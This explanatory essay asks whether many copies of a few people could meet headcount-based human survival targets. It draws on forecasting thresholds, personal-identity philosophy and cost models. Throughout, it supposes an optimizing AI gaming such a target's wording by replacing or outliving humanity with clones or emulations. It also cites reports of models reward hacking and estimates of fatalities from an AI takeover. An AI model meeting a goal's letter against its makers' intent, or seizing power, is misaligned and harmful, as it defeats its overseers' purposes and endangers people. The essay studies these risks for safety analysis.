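# Meeting a human survival target with copies of a few people

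## What is a headcount survival criterion, and how could copies meet it?

A headcount survival criterion is a test of human survival whose only condition is that at least a stated number of humans are alive, for example "At least 5,000 people are living in 2100." These tests are useful to forecasters and AI researchers because "humanity survives" is vague, while a reliable census can settle whether a stated number has been met.

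A headcount criterion depends only on the number of people, so in principle many copies of a handful of people would meet it as easily as the same number of different people. An original is a person from whom copies are made, and a copy is a being that matches an original by design. A clone matches the original only in genes, while a full duplicate has the same body and mind, including memories. An emulation is a computer process that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain. Whether any of these copies would be another human is a hard question, and the answer is assumed to be yes for now.

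This case is a thought experiment. Nobody has observed an AI system doing this, and nobody can currently copy people in the numbers the scenario would require. Its purpose is to find out what a survival target requires by looking for the worst world that still meets it.

An optimizer is a system that searches for the option that scores best on a stated goal. A route planner that compares roads by travel time is a simple example. The optimizer in this case is an AI powerful enough to rearrange the human population. An optimizer gives no weight to anything its goal leaves out, however obvious it seemed to the people who wrote the goal.

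Specification gaming is meeting the letter of a stated goal while missing its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot that scores a point for every minute its camera shows no dirt could get full marks by covering the camera. The robot need not be malicious or stupid to do this, because the scoring rule rewards it.

### Three forms of the test

People who write survival targets may have any of three things in mind, and copying affects them very differently.

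- The stock form: at least N humans are alive at time T.
- The loss form: no more than k people die between now and T.
- The retention form: the people alive now are still alive at T.

Simple bookkeeping connects them:

population at T = population now − deaths + arrivals

Arrivals are births plus, if they count, copies. A stock test constrains only the size of the population, so 8 billion people can die and the population can still be 8 billion if there are 8 billion arrivals. The test has to allow such replacement, because humanity replaces nearly all of its members every century through ordinary deaths and births, and a test that treated this as extinction would be useless. But if copies count as arrivals, the test also allows them to replace the people who die.

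Copying can therefore satisfy a stock test if copies count as humans, enough of them can be made by T, and the test counts the population only at T. A stricter stock test might require that the population never fall below N during the period. Copies made after such a fall would be too late to meet that requirement, but enough copies made beforehand would keep the count from falling below N.

The loss form is harder to satisfy by copying, because a new arrival does not cancel a death. This remains largely true even if, as some views of personal identity imply, a person whose exact duplicate lives on has not really died. If only a few people have copies, nearly everyone who dies leaves no duplicate. The loss form's weak points are its period and its list of causes. Roughly 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so a usable loss test must either set k well above that or count only deaths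 from some named cause. The test can miss slow deaths if its period is short, and natural deaths if it counts only killings.

Only the retention form refers to particular people, so a billion copies of someone else cannot offset the death of anyone who was alive at the start. But nobody lives for ever, so over a century the strict wording fails even if everything goes well. Anyone who wants to use it must either confine it to a few years or soften it, for instance to "nobody dies earlier than they otherwise would".

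### Thresholds that people have used

The most precise numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute that the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The tournament defined "extinction" as a human population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Avoiding extinction in this sense is a stock test with N at 5,000, and avoiding catastrophe is a loss test with k at about 800 million for a population of 8 billion.

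Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe a contest in which specialists and generalists explained their probability judgments about threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. The thresholds gave participants the definite questions that forecasts need and let them distinguish catastrophe from extinction. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median forecasts for AI by 2100 were 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, compared with 12% and 3% among the AI experts.

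The tournament's definition of "extinction" did not require everyone to die, as the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out. Even so, extinction by that definition is very hard to bring about, because people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive at least the start of a nuclear war. A threshold of 5,000 people is sensible for disasters such as wars and plagues. These disasters don't create extra people, so a count that low is good evidence that humanity is finished or nearly so.

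The same institute has since varied the wording in ways that matter for copying. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study of which early events would most change people's forecasts of AI risk, asked whether the population would fall below 5,000 "at any time before 2100" with AI as a proximate cause. This is the stricter kind of stock test, because a dip counts even if copies later restore the number. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together people who disagreed sharply about the danger and asked them about "existential catastrophe", one form of which was a human population that stayed below 1 million continuously for at least a million years. Under a literal reading, a single generation of a million copies would restart the million-year period. The study defines a human as a biological creature that meets any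 of several conditions, which would seem to include clones and exclude emulations.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had a question similar to the tournament's "catastrophe" question. According to Hadshar's summary, it concerned an AI failure that reduces the human population by more than 10%. A reduction in population is deaths minus arrivals. If a billion people died and a billion copies promptly replaced them, that would count as a catastrophe under the tournament's threshold, but not under the Metaculus wording, read literally.

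Eliezer Yudkowsky set his bar in a different kind of argument, to show how little safety he would settle for. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He was answering critics, who sometimes suppose that people with this worry are holding out for perfect safety or a mathematical proof. He would accept a powerful artificial general intelligence (a system at least as capable as people across most kinds of thinking) that carried out some enormous and decisive engineering task, provided it had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He argued that the field is not on course to manage even this, and that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting below certainty of killing everyone.

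His bar is a loss test that sets k at a billion and tolerates a 50% chance of failure. A few lines later, the MIRI text adds a stock test that sets N at just one: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The line is clear enough as a way of saying how bad the prospects are, but if it were treated as an instruction, one person in a locked room would satisfy it.

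Nobody wrote any of these thresholds as a goal for an AI to pursue, so it would be unfair to fault them for not working as one. They matter here because they are attempts to define survival in numbers, and a person drafting a survival target for an AI might well start from one of them.

### Two worlds of 8 billion

Suppose an optimizer has a stock test as its target, and there are two possible worlds. In one, 8 billion different people are alive, roughly as today. In the other, five people have 1.6 billion copies each, which also makes 8 billion. The five originals, if they are still alive, add a negligible number to the total.

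Both worlds pass any stock test with N up to 8 billion, so an optimizer with no other goal has no reason to prefer the world of different people.

Raising N does not prevent copies of a few people from meeting the target. Starting with five people, reaching the tournament's 5,000 takes a thousand of each, and reaching 8 billion takes 1.6 billion of each. A higher N requires more copies but no additional distinct people. Copying is unnecessary only when N is five or less, since the original five already meet the target.

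### Three routes to the five-person world

The five-person world could come about in several ways, and a stock test, which counts the people alive at a single date, cannot distinguish them. Under what might be called replacement, the optimizer kills everyone but five people and replaces the dead with copies of those five. Under succession, nobody kills anyone. The rest of humanity stops having children, for whatever reason, and dies out over a lifetime while copies of the five fill the gap. Under restoration, a disaster, whether or not the optimizer caused it, leaves a few survivors, and the optimizer copies them until the population returns to its earlier size.

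The table sets each route against four tests, taking the tournament's 10% in five years as the loss test.

| Route | At least N alive at T | At least N alive throughout | No more than 10% die in five years | Everyone now alive still alive at T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Passes | Passes if the copies come first | Fails if the killing is fast | Fails |
| Succession | Passes | Passes if copying keeps pace | Can pass | Fails once the dying begins |
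| Restoration | Passes if copying finishes by T | Fails if the survivors number fewer than N | Fails if the disaster is fast | Fails |

Under the tournament's definitions, copies could replace nearly everyone alive today without an extinction or a catastrophe. Suppose 8 billion people die evenly over eighty years while copies keep the total at 8 billion. Leaving aside deaths among the copies, 500 million people would die in each five-year period, a little over 6% of the population and below the 10% threshold for a catastrophe. Deliberate killing could also stay within that threshold. At 800 million deaths every five years, everyone alive today except the five people copied would be dead in fifty years, without more than 10% of the population ever dying within a five-year period. In both cases, the population would stay far above the extinction threshold of 5,000.

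The five-year window excludes some historical disasters. Astral Codex Ten doubted whether anything in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe under the tournament's wording. By its figures, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. Excluding them is reasonable in a forecasting question, which needs precise wording, but an optimizer working to the same wording could avoid meeting the definition of a catastrophe by spreading the deaths over a long enough period.

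Yudkowsky's bar sets no time limit, so an AI that kills more than a billion people fails it, however slowly it kills them. But the bar counts only killings, so succession, which involves none, would meet it. Restoration after a natural pandemic would also meet it, because the AI arrives after the deaths and only adds people. An AI that took this route may have harmed nobody, yet the world would end up with 8 billion people who have only as much variety as five.

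## Does a copy count as another human?

Every way of reaching the five-person world depends on each copy adding one to the number of living humans. If copies add nothing, five people with 1.6 billion copies each are still five people, and an optimizer that made them would miss its target. To count, a copy must be human and must be a different person from its original. Kinds of copy differ in how easily they meet these conditions, and they differ widely in how close biologists and engineers are to making them.

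### Clones

To clone an adult mammal, biologists remove an egg's nucleus, which contains nearly all the egg's DNA, and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. A surrogate mother then carries the embryo.

A human clone would be born as a baby and would be a new person, much like an identical twin of the original born decades later. Identical twins come from one fertilised egg and share almost all their DNA, yet everyone counts them as two people. If anything, a clone has a stronger claim to be a separate person, since she would develop in a different womb and grow up in a different family and period.

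No human clone has been confirmed, but biologists have cloned other primates. TRT World's *The first monkeys have been created in a lab. Are humans next?* reported the birth of two long-tailed macaques in Shanghai, the only births from 79 cloned embryos. Muming Poo, who directed the institute responsible, said the technique could in principle clone humans. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute called it "very inefficient and hazardous" and said that splitting an embryo would have been a simpler way to produce two identical monkeys.

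Rhesus monkeys proved harder to clone. In *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report transferring 484 cloned embryos to 96 surrogates and getting one live birth, an infant that died within a day. They found abnormal placentas, so in later clones they replaced the outer cells, which form the placenta, with those from embryos conceived with sperm. They started with 113 cloned embryos and transferred 11 to seven surrogates. One healthy male was born, and he was more than two years old when they wrote up the work.

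In *Molecular Mechanisms of Somatic Cell Cloning and Other Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, Samiec (2024) counts 25 cloned mammal species and reports that between 0.1% and 5% of reconstructed eggs produce offspring. Livestock breeders now clone animals in batches. According to Down To Earth's *China clones 10 healthy yaks in high-altitude livestock breeding breakthrough* (2026), a team in Tibet produced ten cloned yaks within two weeks and plans a herd of more than 100 by 2028.

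Human cloning therefore looks possible, but wasteful and dangerous for the women and children involved. At the rhesus rate of one survivor from 113 embryos, 5,000 clones would take about 565,000 embryos, and 8 billion clones would take about 900 billion.

### Full duplicates

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a machine on Earth that records the state of every cell in his body, destroying the body in the process, and radios the record to Mars. A second machine there builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button on Earth and has the cut Parfit got while shaving that morning.

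Such a replica would be human by any biological test. It is less obvious that he is someone other than Parfit while only one of them exists, and some readers will think that Parfit has travelled to Mars. Parfit therefore changes the story so that two men who are exactly alike exist at once. A newer scanner leaves him alive on Earth, but with a damaged heart that will kill him in a few days, and he talks to his replica over a video link. "When I pinch myself, he feels nothing," Parfit writes, and the replica will live for another forty years after Parfit dies.

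Nobody in 2026 can make a full duplicate of a living person, because no instrument can record every cell and no machine can assemble a body from such a record.

### Emulations

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which merely gives the same outputs as its target, from an emulation, which gives them by reproducing the causes inside the target, down to some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might capture the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would have the memory or report that it was missing. A chatbot that talks like a dead relative is therefore not a copy of that relative in the sense that matters here.

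Whether an emulation is human depends on what "human" means in the target. A biological definition would exclude it because it has no living body. A definition based on the mind might include it, but only if a computer running the right program has experiences, which philosophers dispute.

How a copy is made affects whether it adds to the number of humans. Chalmers (2014) describes two methods in *Mind Uploading*. In one, engineers gradually replace parts of the brain, which turns one person into one emulation and leaves the total unchanged. In the other, they scan the brain and load the result into a computer. The same file could then run on any number of computers, so each emulation after the first would need only the hardware and power to run it.

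In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Mark Walker describes this puzzle in terms of types and tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed book is a token of it. Walker argues that uploading preserves a person's type but not the token. A headcount counts tokens, in the way that a library with a thousand copies of one novel has a thousand books, even though they share one title.

Human emulation is a long way behind cloning. The most advanced emulation so far of a whole brain in a body is of a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a virtual body, and it produced several behaviours. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress". Zanichelli and colleagues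 note that computers can already run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons. They also found that no method had yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once in enough detail to detect each spike of activity.

The main obstacle is measuring the brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports that the landmark 2024 map of human brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre. Such mapping generally needs chemically preserved tissue, so it cannot follow a living brain as it changes. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project of uncertain feasibility that plans to spend five years just collecting data to train its model. Asimov Press' essay *Building Brains on a Computer*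 (January 2026) predicts the first human brain on a computer within decades, but not in the next few years. This forecast rests partly on a new AI tool for tracing neurons, so faster progress in AI could bring the date forward.

### Near-copies

A near-copy is a copy that someone has altered slightly, or one that has become different from its original through different experiences. Any full duplicate becomes a near-copy almost at once, because it wakes up in a different place. Biologists can already make near-copies in the genetic sense. Liao and colleagues mention earlier work that cloned gene-edited monkeys. Near-copies of a human mind are as far off as exact copies.

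A near-copy is human if an exact copy would have been, and its differences from the original only strengthen the case that it is a different person. It is harder to say how much change it takes before a single successor stops being the original. Parfit imagines surgeons replacing varying numbers of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's. If they replace a few, he wakes up with a new liking for acting. If they replace all his cells, the person who wakes up is a replica of Garbo. Parfit thinks that in the middle of this range, "Is it me?" has no answer, and that someone who knew every physical and mental fact would have nothing left to learn.

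Whoever wakes up counts as one living person in a census, whether or not that person is Parfit. If the unaltered Parfit is still alive in the next room, there are two people to count.

### Three ways to count

Even if everyone agrees that copies are human, a census needs a rule about what to count. The simplest rule is to count living bodies, or running minds if emulations are included. This is the default for a headcount criterion, and it gives a count of 8 billion for the five-person world.

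Another rule counts persons by psychological continuity. Parfit defines this using direct connections between a person at one time and at another, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. Connectedness is strong if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so it can link a woman of sixty to the girl of ten whose days she has mostly forgotten. On what Parfit calls the psychological criterion, a later person is the same as an earlier one if they are continuous in this way, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched.

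Copying makes psychological continuity branch. If a woman has two exact duplicates, each is continuous with her past, but they cannot both be her, because then they would be the same person as each other. Parfit (1993) points out that continuity carries over only in one direction in time, so the earlier person is continuous with both successors, but they are not continuous with each other. Under the psychological criterion, then, 1.6 billion duplicates of one woman are 1.6 billion people. On David Lewis's rival account, which Parfit discussed in 1976, someone who is going to divide is two people all along, who share their early years. That changes the number of people before the division, but there are still two afterwards.

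One could drop the rule against branching and treat everyone who descends from the same original as one person in many bodies. Parfit considered describing a divided person this way in 1971. On this view, the five-person world would contain only five people, at least if the copies share their originals' memories. But this view has strange results. Thornley points out in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* that you could meet a stranger who was living your own life and could tell you your latest news. It would also mean that if one copy murdered another, nobody would have died.

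The remaining rule counts qualitatively distinct streams of experience. Two minds count as one if they think and feel exactly the same things from start to finish, and as two if their experiences differ at all.

The table applies these rules to the five-person world, assuming emulations are conscious and count as human. "Lockstep" means all the copies of a person run the same program in the same virtual surroundings, so their experiences never differ.

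| How the copies are made | Bodies or minds | Persons by continuity | Continuity, with branches grouped | Distinct streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic clones | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Duplicates, emulations or slight near-copies leading different lives | 8 billion | 8 billion | 5 | 8 billion |
| Exact emulations in lockstep | 8 billion | 8 billion | 5 | 5 |

No rule in the table lowers the count when the copies are clones, because a clone shares no memories or experiences with anyone. The two rules that can produce a count of five work only against copies of minds, which nobody can yet make. They don't stop anyone from meeting the target with clones, the kind of copy closest to being practical.

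### One experience or two?

One possible reason to count distinct streams, and so to count two people who feel the same pain as one, is that there is only one pain. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks how many experiences there are when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. Duplication is the view that there are two, which happen to be alike, and unification is the view that there is one, produced by both brains.

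Bostrom argues for Duplication, mainly by showing that Unification has troubling implications. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so suffering gives no reason not to make the copy. By the same reasoning, torturing a person would be less wrong, or not wrong at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else.

Such copies may well exist. Bostrom cites evidence that the universe is probably infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were also true, every experience would occur whatever anyone did, so nobody could cause or prevent pain.

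Unification also creates a problem about evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and others, through some fault or illusion, get 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because, if the true figure is 2.7, far more observers will get that reading than 3.1. But Unification counts identical experiences once, however often they occur, so the false reading would be as common as the true one and measurements would provide no evidence of the true temperature.

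The pain case is probably the most persuasive, since it needs no cosmology. A defender of Unification could still accept these results or look for another way to avoid them, and Bostrom replies only that the alternatives would be less natural. He found one explicit defender in the literature, Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Both receive the same inputs while a surgeon swaps their matter piece by piece. Zuboff argues that you never seem to move during the operation, yet you end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides from the start. Bostrom answers that there are two brains throughout, each with its own experience, and that it makes no difference whether we say the brains changed places or exchanged their matter.

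Duplication removes the best reason for counting identical minds only once, but it does not settle how many persons there are. Bostrom leaves that question aside and allows that one person might have two identical experiences at once.

It also creates a problem for anyone who counts running minds. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that is running a conscious mind. Someone slits every component lengthwise and slides a sheet of insulation between the halves. Each half of the computer now carries out the whole computation independently, so on Duplication there are two minds where there was one. An optimizer could double its population this way without designing anyone new. Bostrom also argues that with unreliable components, the number of experiences need not be a whole number.

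Even if Bostrom is wrong and Unification is true, Unification would do little to stop the exploit, because it merges only experiences that are exactly the same. Any noticeable difference makes an experience count separately, however similar it is to another. An optimizer could put each emulation in a room with a row of 31 tiles on the wall, each either black or white. There are over 2 billion possible patterns, enough to give each of a person's 1.6 billion copies a different view. This change alone would raise the number of distinct streams from five to 8 billion.

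Unification would not protect the 8 billion different people alive today either. If the universe is infinite, all their experiences also occur elsewhere, so a target stated in distinct experiences would be met even if everyone on Earth died.

### What a copy is owed

One argument for giving clones and diverged copies the full standing of human beings is that they have the traits that make it wrong to kill or torture anyone. A clone can be hungry, fall in love and fear death. So can a full duplicate, who also has a remembered childhood and plans for next week. None of these traits depends on how a person came into existence. We already apply this principle to children. A child conceived to secure an inheritance or save a marriage has the same rights as any other, and by the same reasoning so does a copy made only to meet a quota.

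Suppose a hospital duplicates a nurse during an emergency and then loses the record of which woman is the original. Both remember training for the job, and both expect to go home to the same flat. If only originals counted, killing only one of them would be murder, and neither the women nor any doctor could find out which one. A court might have to divide the nurse's property and decide what becomes of her marriage, but those disputes have no bearing on whether either woman may be killed.

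The argument that an exact copy is replaceable applies equally to the original, so it gives no reason to rank the original higher. Parfit lends the argument some support, since he thinks that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. If either nurse died a minute after the duplication, almost nothing of her memories or character would be lost, because the other would share them. The argument weakens as the two women's lives diverge, since after ten years one may have children whom the other has never met.

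A rule that excluded only copies too similar to their originals would need a cut-off. Thornley discusses a machine that turns one person into another over a thousand settings, where the people at neighbouring settings differ by a few cells and faint memories. He is writing about how to value whole populations, and he argues that such small differences should not greatly affect value. It is at least as hard to believe that such a small difference could determine whether somebody has a right to life.

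The case is weaker for emulations because it depends on whether they are conscious. If they are, the same reasons apply to them. Killing the billionth copy would be unacceptable even if he made the world better by less than the first copy did.

So refusing to count copies could close the loophole in a survival target, but it would deny the standing of real people. Suppose a pandemic leaves five survivors and an AI restores the population with their clones. Under a rule that counts only originals, humanity would be extinct by the tournament's definition while 8 billion people went about their lives. If all 8 billion clones died, the score of an optimizer following that rule would not change. Their world is missing nearly everyone else, but the clones are not to blame for that.

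## Would an AI choose copies of a few people?

Even if every copy counts as a human, an optimizer needs a reason to make copies when billions of different people are already alive. The argument that it would have one rests on four premises:

1. The survival target depends only on the number of people, so variety among them earns nothing.
2. No other goal gives the optimizer a reason to keep that variety.
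3. Copies of a few people cost less than the same number of different people.
4. The optimizer looks for the cheapest way to meet its target.

If all four premises hold, the optimizer will meet its target with copies of a few people. "Cost" here means anything the optimizer could use for something else, such as energy, land or time. The first premise is true of any headcount criterion by definition. The other three are claims about a machine that nobody has built, and any of them could be false.

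### The letter of the target

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom coined the term "perverse instantiation" for achieving a goal in a way that fits its wording but that the people who set the goal would hate. In an essay for the think tank IEET, the philosopher John Danaher describes programmers who ask an AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. The AI instead paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin, because that is less work. If the programmers forbid it to touch the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres.

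Bostrom attributes this to biases and filters that keep some options from occurring to people. Someone who writes "at least a million humans are alive" pictures towns and families. She doesn't think to rule out a million copies of one woman, because nobody has ever had to.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the same problem in terms of measurement and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Headcounts have been a good measure of human variety because, identical twins aside, every birth adds somebody genetically new. An optimizer can raise the headcount without adding variety by copying people.

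An AI might copy a few people to meet a survival target even if it knew that nobody wanted this. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and any good one could explain why a million clones of one woman are not what people mean by the survival of humanity. But an AI can understand what people meant without having that as its goal, just as a tax lawyer can know what the legislature intended and still use a loophole. Bostrom accepts that the AI may understand, but writes that its final goal is to make people happy, "not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code".

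How good this answer is depends on where an AI's goals come from. It fits a system that has a goal written in code and searches for ways to achieve it. Danaher notes that critics such as Richard Loosemore think developers need not build AI that way. A language model learns much of what people want along with what their words mean, so it may never treat a target as just a formula. Still, developers also train these models to get high scores. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, reports that models sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while mentioning them in their written reasoning. So current systems can understand what people intend and still not do it.

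### Would anything else protect variety?

An AI might keep different people because it likes variety, even though its target doesn't require it. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that this would be a lucky accident. He thinks human values have several parts, and that losing just one could leave a future with almost nothing worth having. He compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine out of ten digits right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

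His best-known example is boredom. A species that shared nearly all human values but felt much less boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever, perhaps with slightly different pixel colours each time. Everyone would be having a wonderful time, but from a human point of view, almost everything of value would be missing.

An intelligent system would not necessarily avoid this. It would miss better options if it never tried anything new, but Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom*, written the same month, that it can explore only as much as is useful. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it puts much of its resources into finding better methods. As the search turns up less, it moves its resources into production, and at every stage it repeats the best method it knows. Evolution may have given people a taste for novelty because exploring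 was useful, but people, unlike this AI, now want novelty for its own sake.

The same reasoning applies to an optimizer that needs living humans. It might study many people to find out whom to copy, but after that it would have no use for the differences between them.

In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the conclusion. He asked whether the universe had really been so lucky to produce human-like values. Another commenter agreed that relentless pursuit of one badly chosen goal would make for a dull universe, but thought it could happen only if a single system gained an overwhelming advantage and kept it. This objection also applies to the copying argument, because its optimizer must be strong enough to rearrange the human population without anyone stopping it.

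A bigger problem for the second premise is that sparing people may take so few resources that an AI would need hardly any reason to do it. Ryan Greenblatt argues this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. He supposes that AIs acting against their developers' intentions have taken effectively all power. He thinks that if they had no reason at all to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that boiled the oceans or took the planet apart. But protecting people through the expansion would probably delay it by less than a month, which would lose the AIs less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might take closer to a trillionth.

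Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to spare people at about 85%. They might care a little themselves, or another party, such as an alien civilisation, might offer them something in return. He gives about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal, be in an industrial race with one another, or never act on such a low priority. Together, these figures imply a roughly 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives, and for people killed in the takeover itself or by AIs that actively want them dead, he estimates that about half of all living people would die in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction.

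A commenter who accepted the outline of this argument put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Most of the disagreement is about this probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

Whether an AI would choose copies also depends on what it cares about. An AI that cares even slightly whether each living person dies has a reason to spare all of them, while one that only wants humans to exist can satisfy that wish with copies. A headcount target gives an AI the second kind of motive. Greenblatt's definitions illustrate the difference, since he counts uploading people against their considered wishes as killing them.

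*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the wrong kind of caring with an AI that loves symmetry and, by a strange chance, ranks human beings as very symmetrical. The people alive today would still not be the most symmetrical ones possible, so the AI could do better by repeatedly cloning the most symmetrical person it could find. It would also have no reason to let the clones move around when it could store them with few resources. The essay compares this to poultry farming. Farmers who wanted eggs and meat bred hens that laid faster, and some modern chickens grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. Any pressure to treat the chickens better comes from people who care about the chickens themselves.

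A second goal therefore has to be chosen carefully. A standard ethical theory might not work, since several of them also favour copies. An AI might also find ways to game an added score for variety or an instruction to respect its designers' intentions.

### What copies would cost

A small model shows when the third premise is true. Let N be the number of living people the target requires and k the number of originals. Each original costs F once, for a scan good enough to copy from, and each living instance costs c to keep going for as long as the target lasts. The optimizer wants to reach N as cheaply as possible, so it minimises

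total cost = (k × F) + (N × c)

Once N is fixed, the second term doesn't depend on the number of originals. Only the first term can still be reduced, and it is smallest when k is one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is 1 million people and F is 1,000. Running an emulation costs 1 unit, and keeping a biological person alive costs 100.

| Way of reaching 1 million people | One-off cost | Running cost | Total |
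|---|---|---|---|
| Scan one person, run 1 million emulations | 1,000 | 1 million | 1.001 million |
| Scan five people, run 200,000 emulations of each | 5,000 | 1 million | 1.005 million |
| Leave 1 million different people alive | 0 | 100 million | 100 million |
| Scan 1 million people, run one emulation of each | 1 billion | 1 million | 1.001 billion |

Keeping a million different people alive costs about 100 times as much as copying one person, and scanning a million people separately costs about 1,000 times as much. Using five originals instead of one adds only 0.4% to the cost, so an optimizer that cared even slightly about variety could afford a few more.

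The saving compared with supporting people already alive comes entirely from running minds on computers, which costs 1 per person, compared with 100 for a person with a body. Copying bodies would save nothing, because a million full duplicates of one woman would need as much food and housing as a million different people, and making them would add to the cost.

Cloning is an even less efficient way to add people. Each clone needs an egg, a surrogate mother and a childhood, and current methods also produce failed embryos, whereas couples have different children without laboratory work. If an AI needed more biological people, ordinary births would usually take fewer resources. So the third premise is most plausible for emulations and least plausible for clones. But a biological definition of "human" excludes emulations, while clones count as extra people under every counting rule considered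 so far.

An optimizer might choose clones if some people need fewer resources than others. Suppose one man eats so little that keeping him alive takes 90 units of resources, while everyone else takes 100. A million clones of him would save 10 million units compared with a million other people, so the optimizer would gain by cloning him if making the clones took less than that. This saving would favour a uniform population even if F were zero.

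Taken literally, the model implies using a single original, but an optimizer that worried about failure would probably want more. Suppose each original has an independent 1% chance of carrying a hidden flaw that eventually destroys all of that person's copies. With one original, there is a 1% chance of losing everybody. If the optimizer instead made 10,527 emulations of each of 100 people, it could lose every copy of five of them and still have a million people left. The chance of losing more than five is about one in 2,000, and the total cost is about 1.15 million, only 15% more than with one original. On these figures, caution raises the number of originals from one to a hundred, still far fewer than a million.

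### People who already exist

All of this assumes that keeping each existing person alive takes the optimizer 100 units of resources. That may be far too high, because existing people do not have to be made and mostly feed themselves. Let u be the resources needed to leave one of them alone. Copying one person takes fewer resources only if u is greater than c + F/N, which is 1.001 in this example. If u is 0.01, the result reverses: leaving a million people alone takes 10,000 units and copying one person takes 1.001 million, so doing nothing is the least demanding way to meet the target.

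The size of u depends on the optimizer's other goals. If the headcount is its only goal, it has no other use for farmland or sunlight and loses nothing by letting people have them. It might even have no reason to economise. The dangerous case is an AI with another goal, to which its designers have added a headcount as a constraint. For example, it might have to build as many computers as possible while keeping at least a million humans alive. A data centre could then replace any wheat field, so u is high and emulations, which need few resources, look attractive.

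People may fight back if an AI tries to get rid of them. Greenblatt thinks killing large numbers of people might help AIs seize or keep power, but he also mentions that sparing people could help AIs keep human allies during a transition. Either effect could outweigh the difference in resources between feeding a person and running a program.

Of the three routes to a world of copies, replacement makes sense only if leaving existing people alone has serious drawbacks for the optimizer. Succession doesn't require killing anyone, but the optimizer must wait a lifetime for the present population to die out. The objection that an optimizer could meet the target by doing nothing doesn't apply to restoration, because too few people are left. Five survivors could not have a million descendants within a century by ordinary births, so an optimizer with that deadline would need a faster method.

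### Stopping at the first adequate answer

The fourth premise depends on the AI choosing the solution that takes the fewest resources. Designers could try to build an AI that satisfices, meaning it accepts the first option that is good enough. If 8 billion people are alive and the target is a million, such an AI might find that the target is already met and do nothing more.

According to Danaher's essay, Bostrom doubts that a threshold would make an AI stop. An AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It might have miscounted, so it keeps making more to reduce the small chance of failure. Similarly, an AI with a headcount target could keep adding people in case the census was wrong, and emulations would be a convenient way to add them. Telling the AI to stop once it is 95% confident would remove the need for endless checking, but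 Bostrom replies that it might still reach 95% by a method no human would think of.

Danaher admits that he does not know what to make of this, and wonders how far-fetched a possibility can be before it stops counting as a risk. The reply seems weak when a headcount target is comfortably met. If 8 billion people are alive, an AI that only has to be 95% sure there are a million does not need an ingenious method. The reply is much stronger after a disaster, because the first adequate plan the AI finds may then depend on what equipment it has ready. If that is a scanner and a warehouse of computers, it could choose copies without comparing costs.

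### Copies without an optimizer

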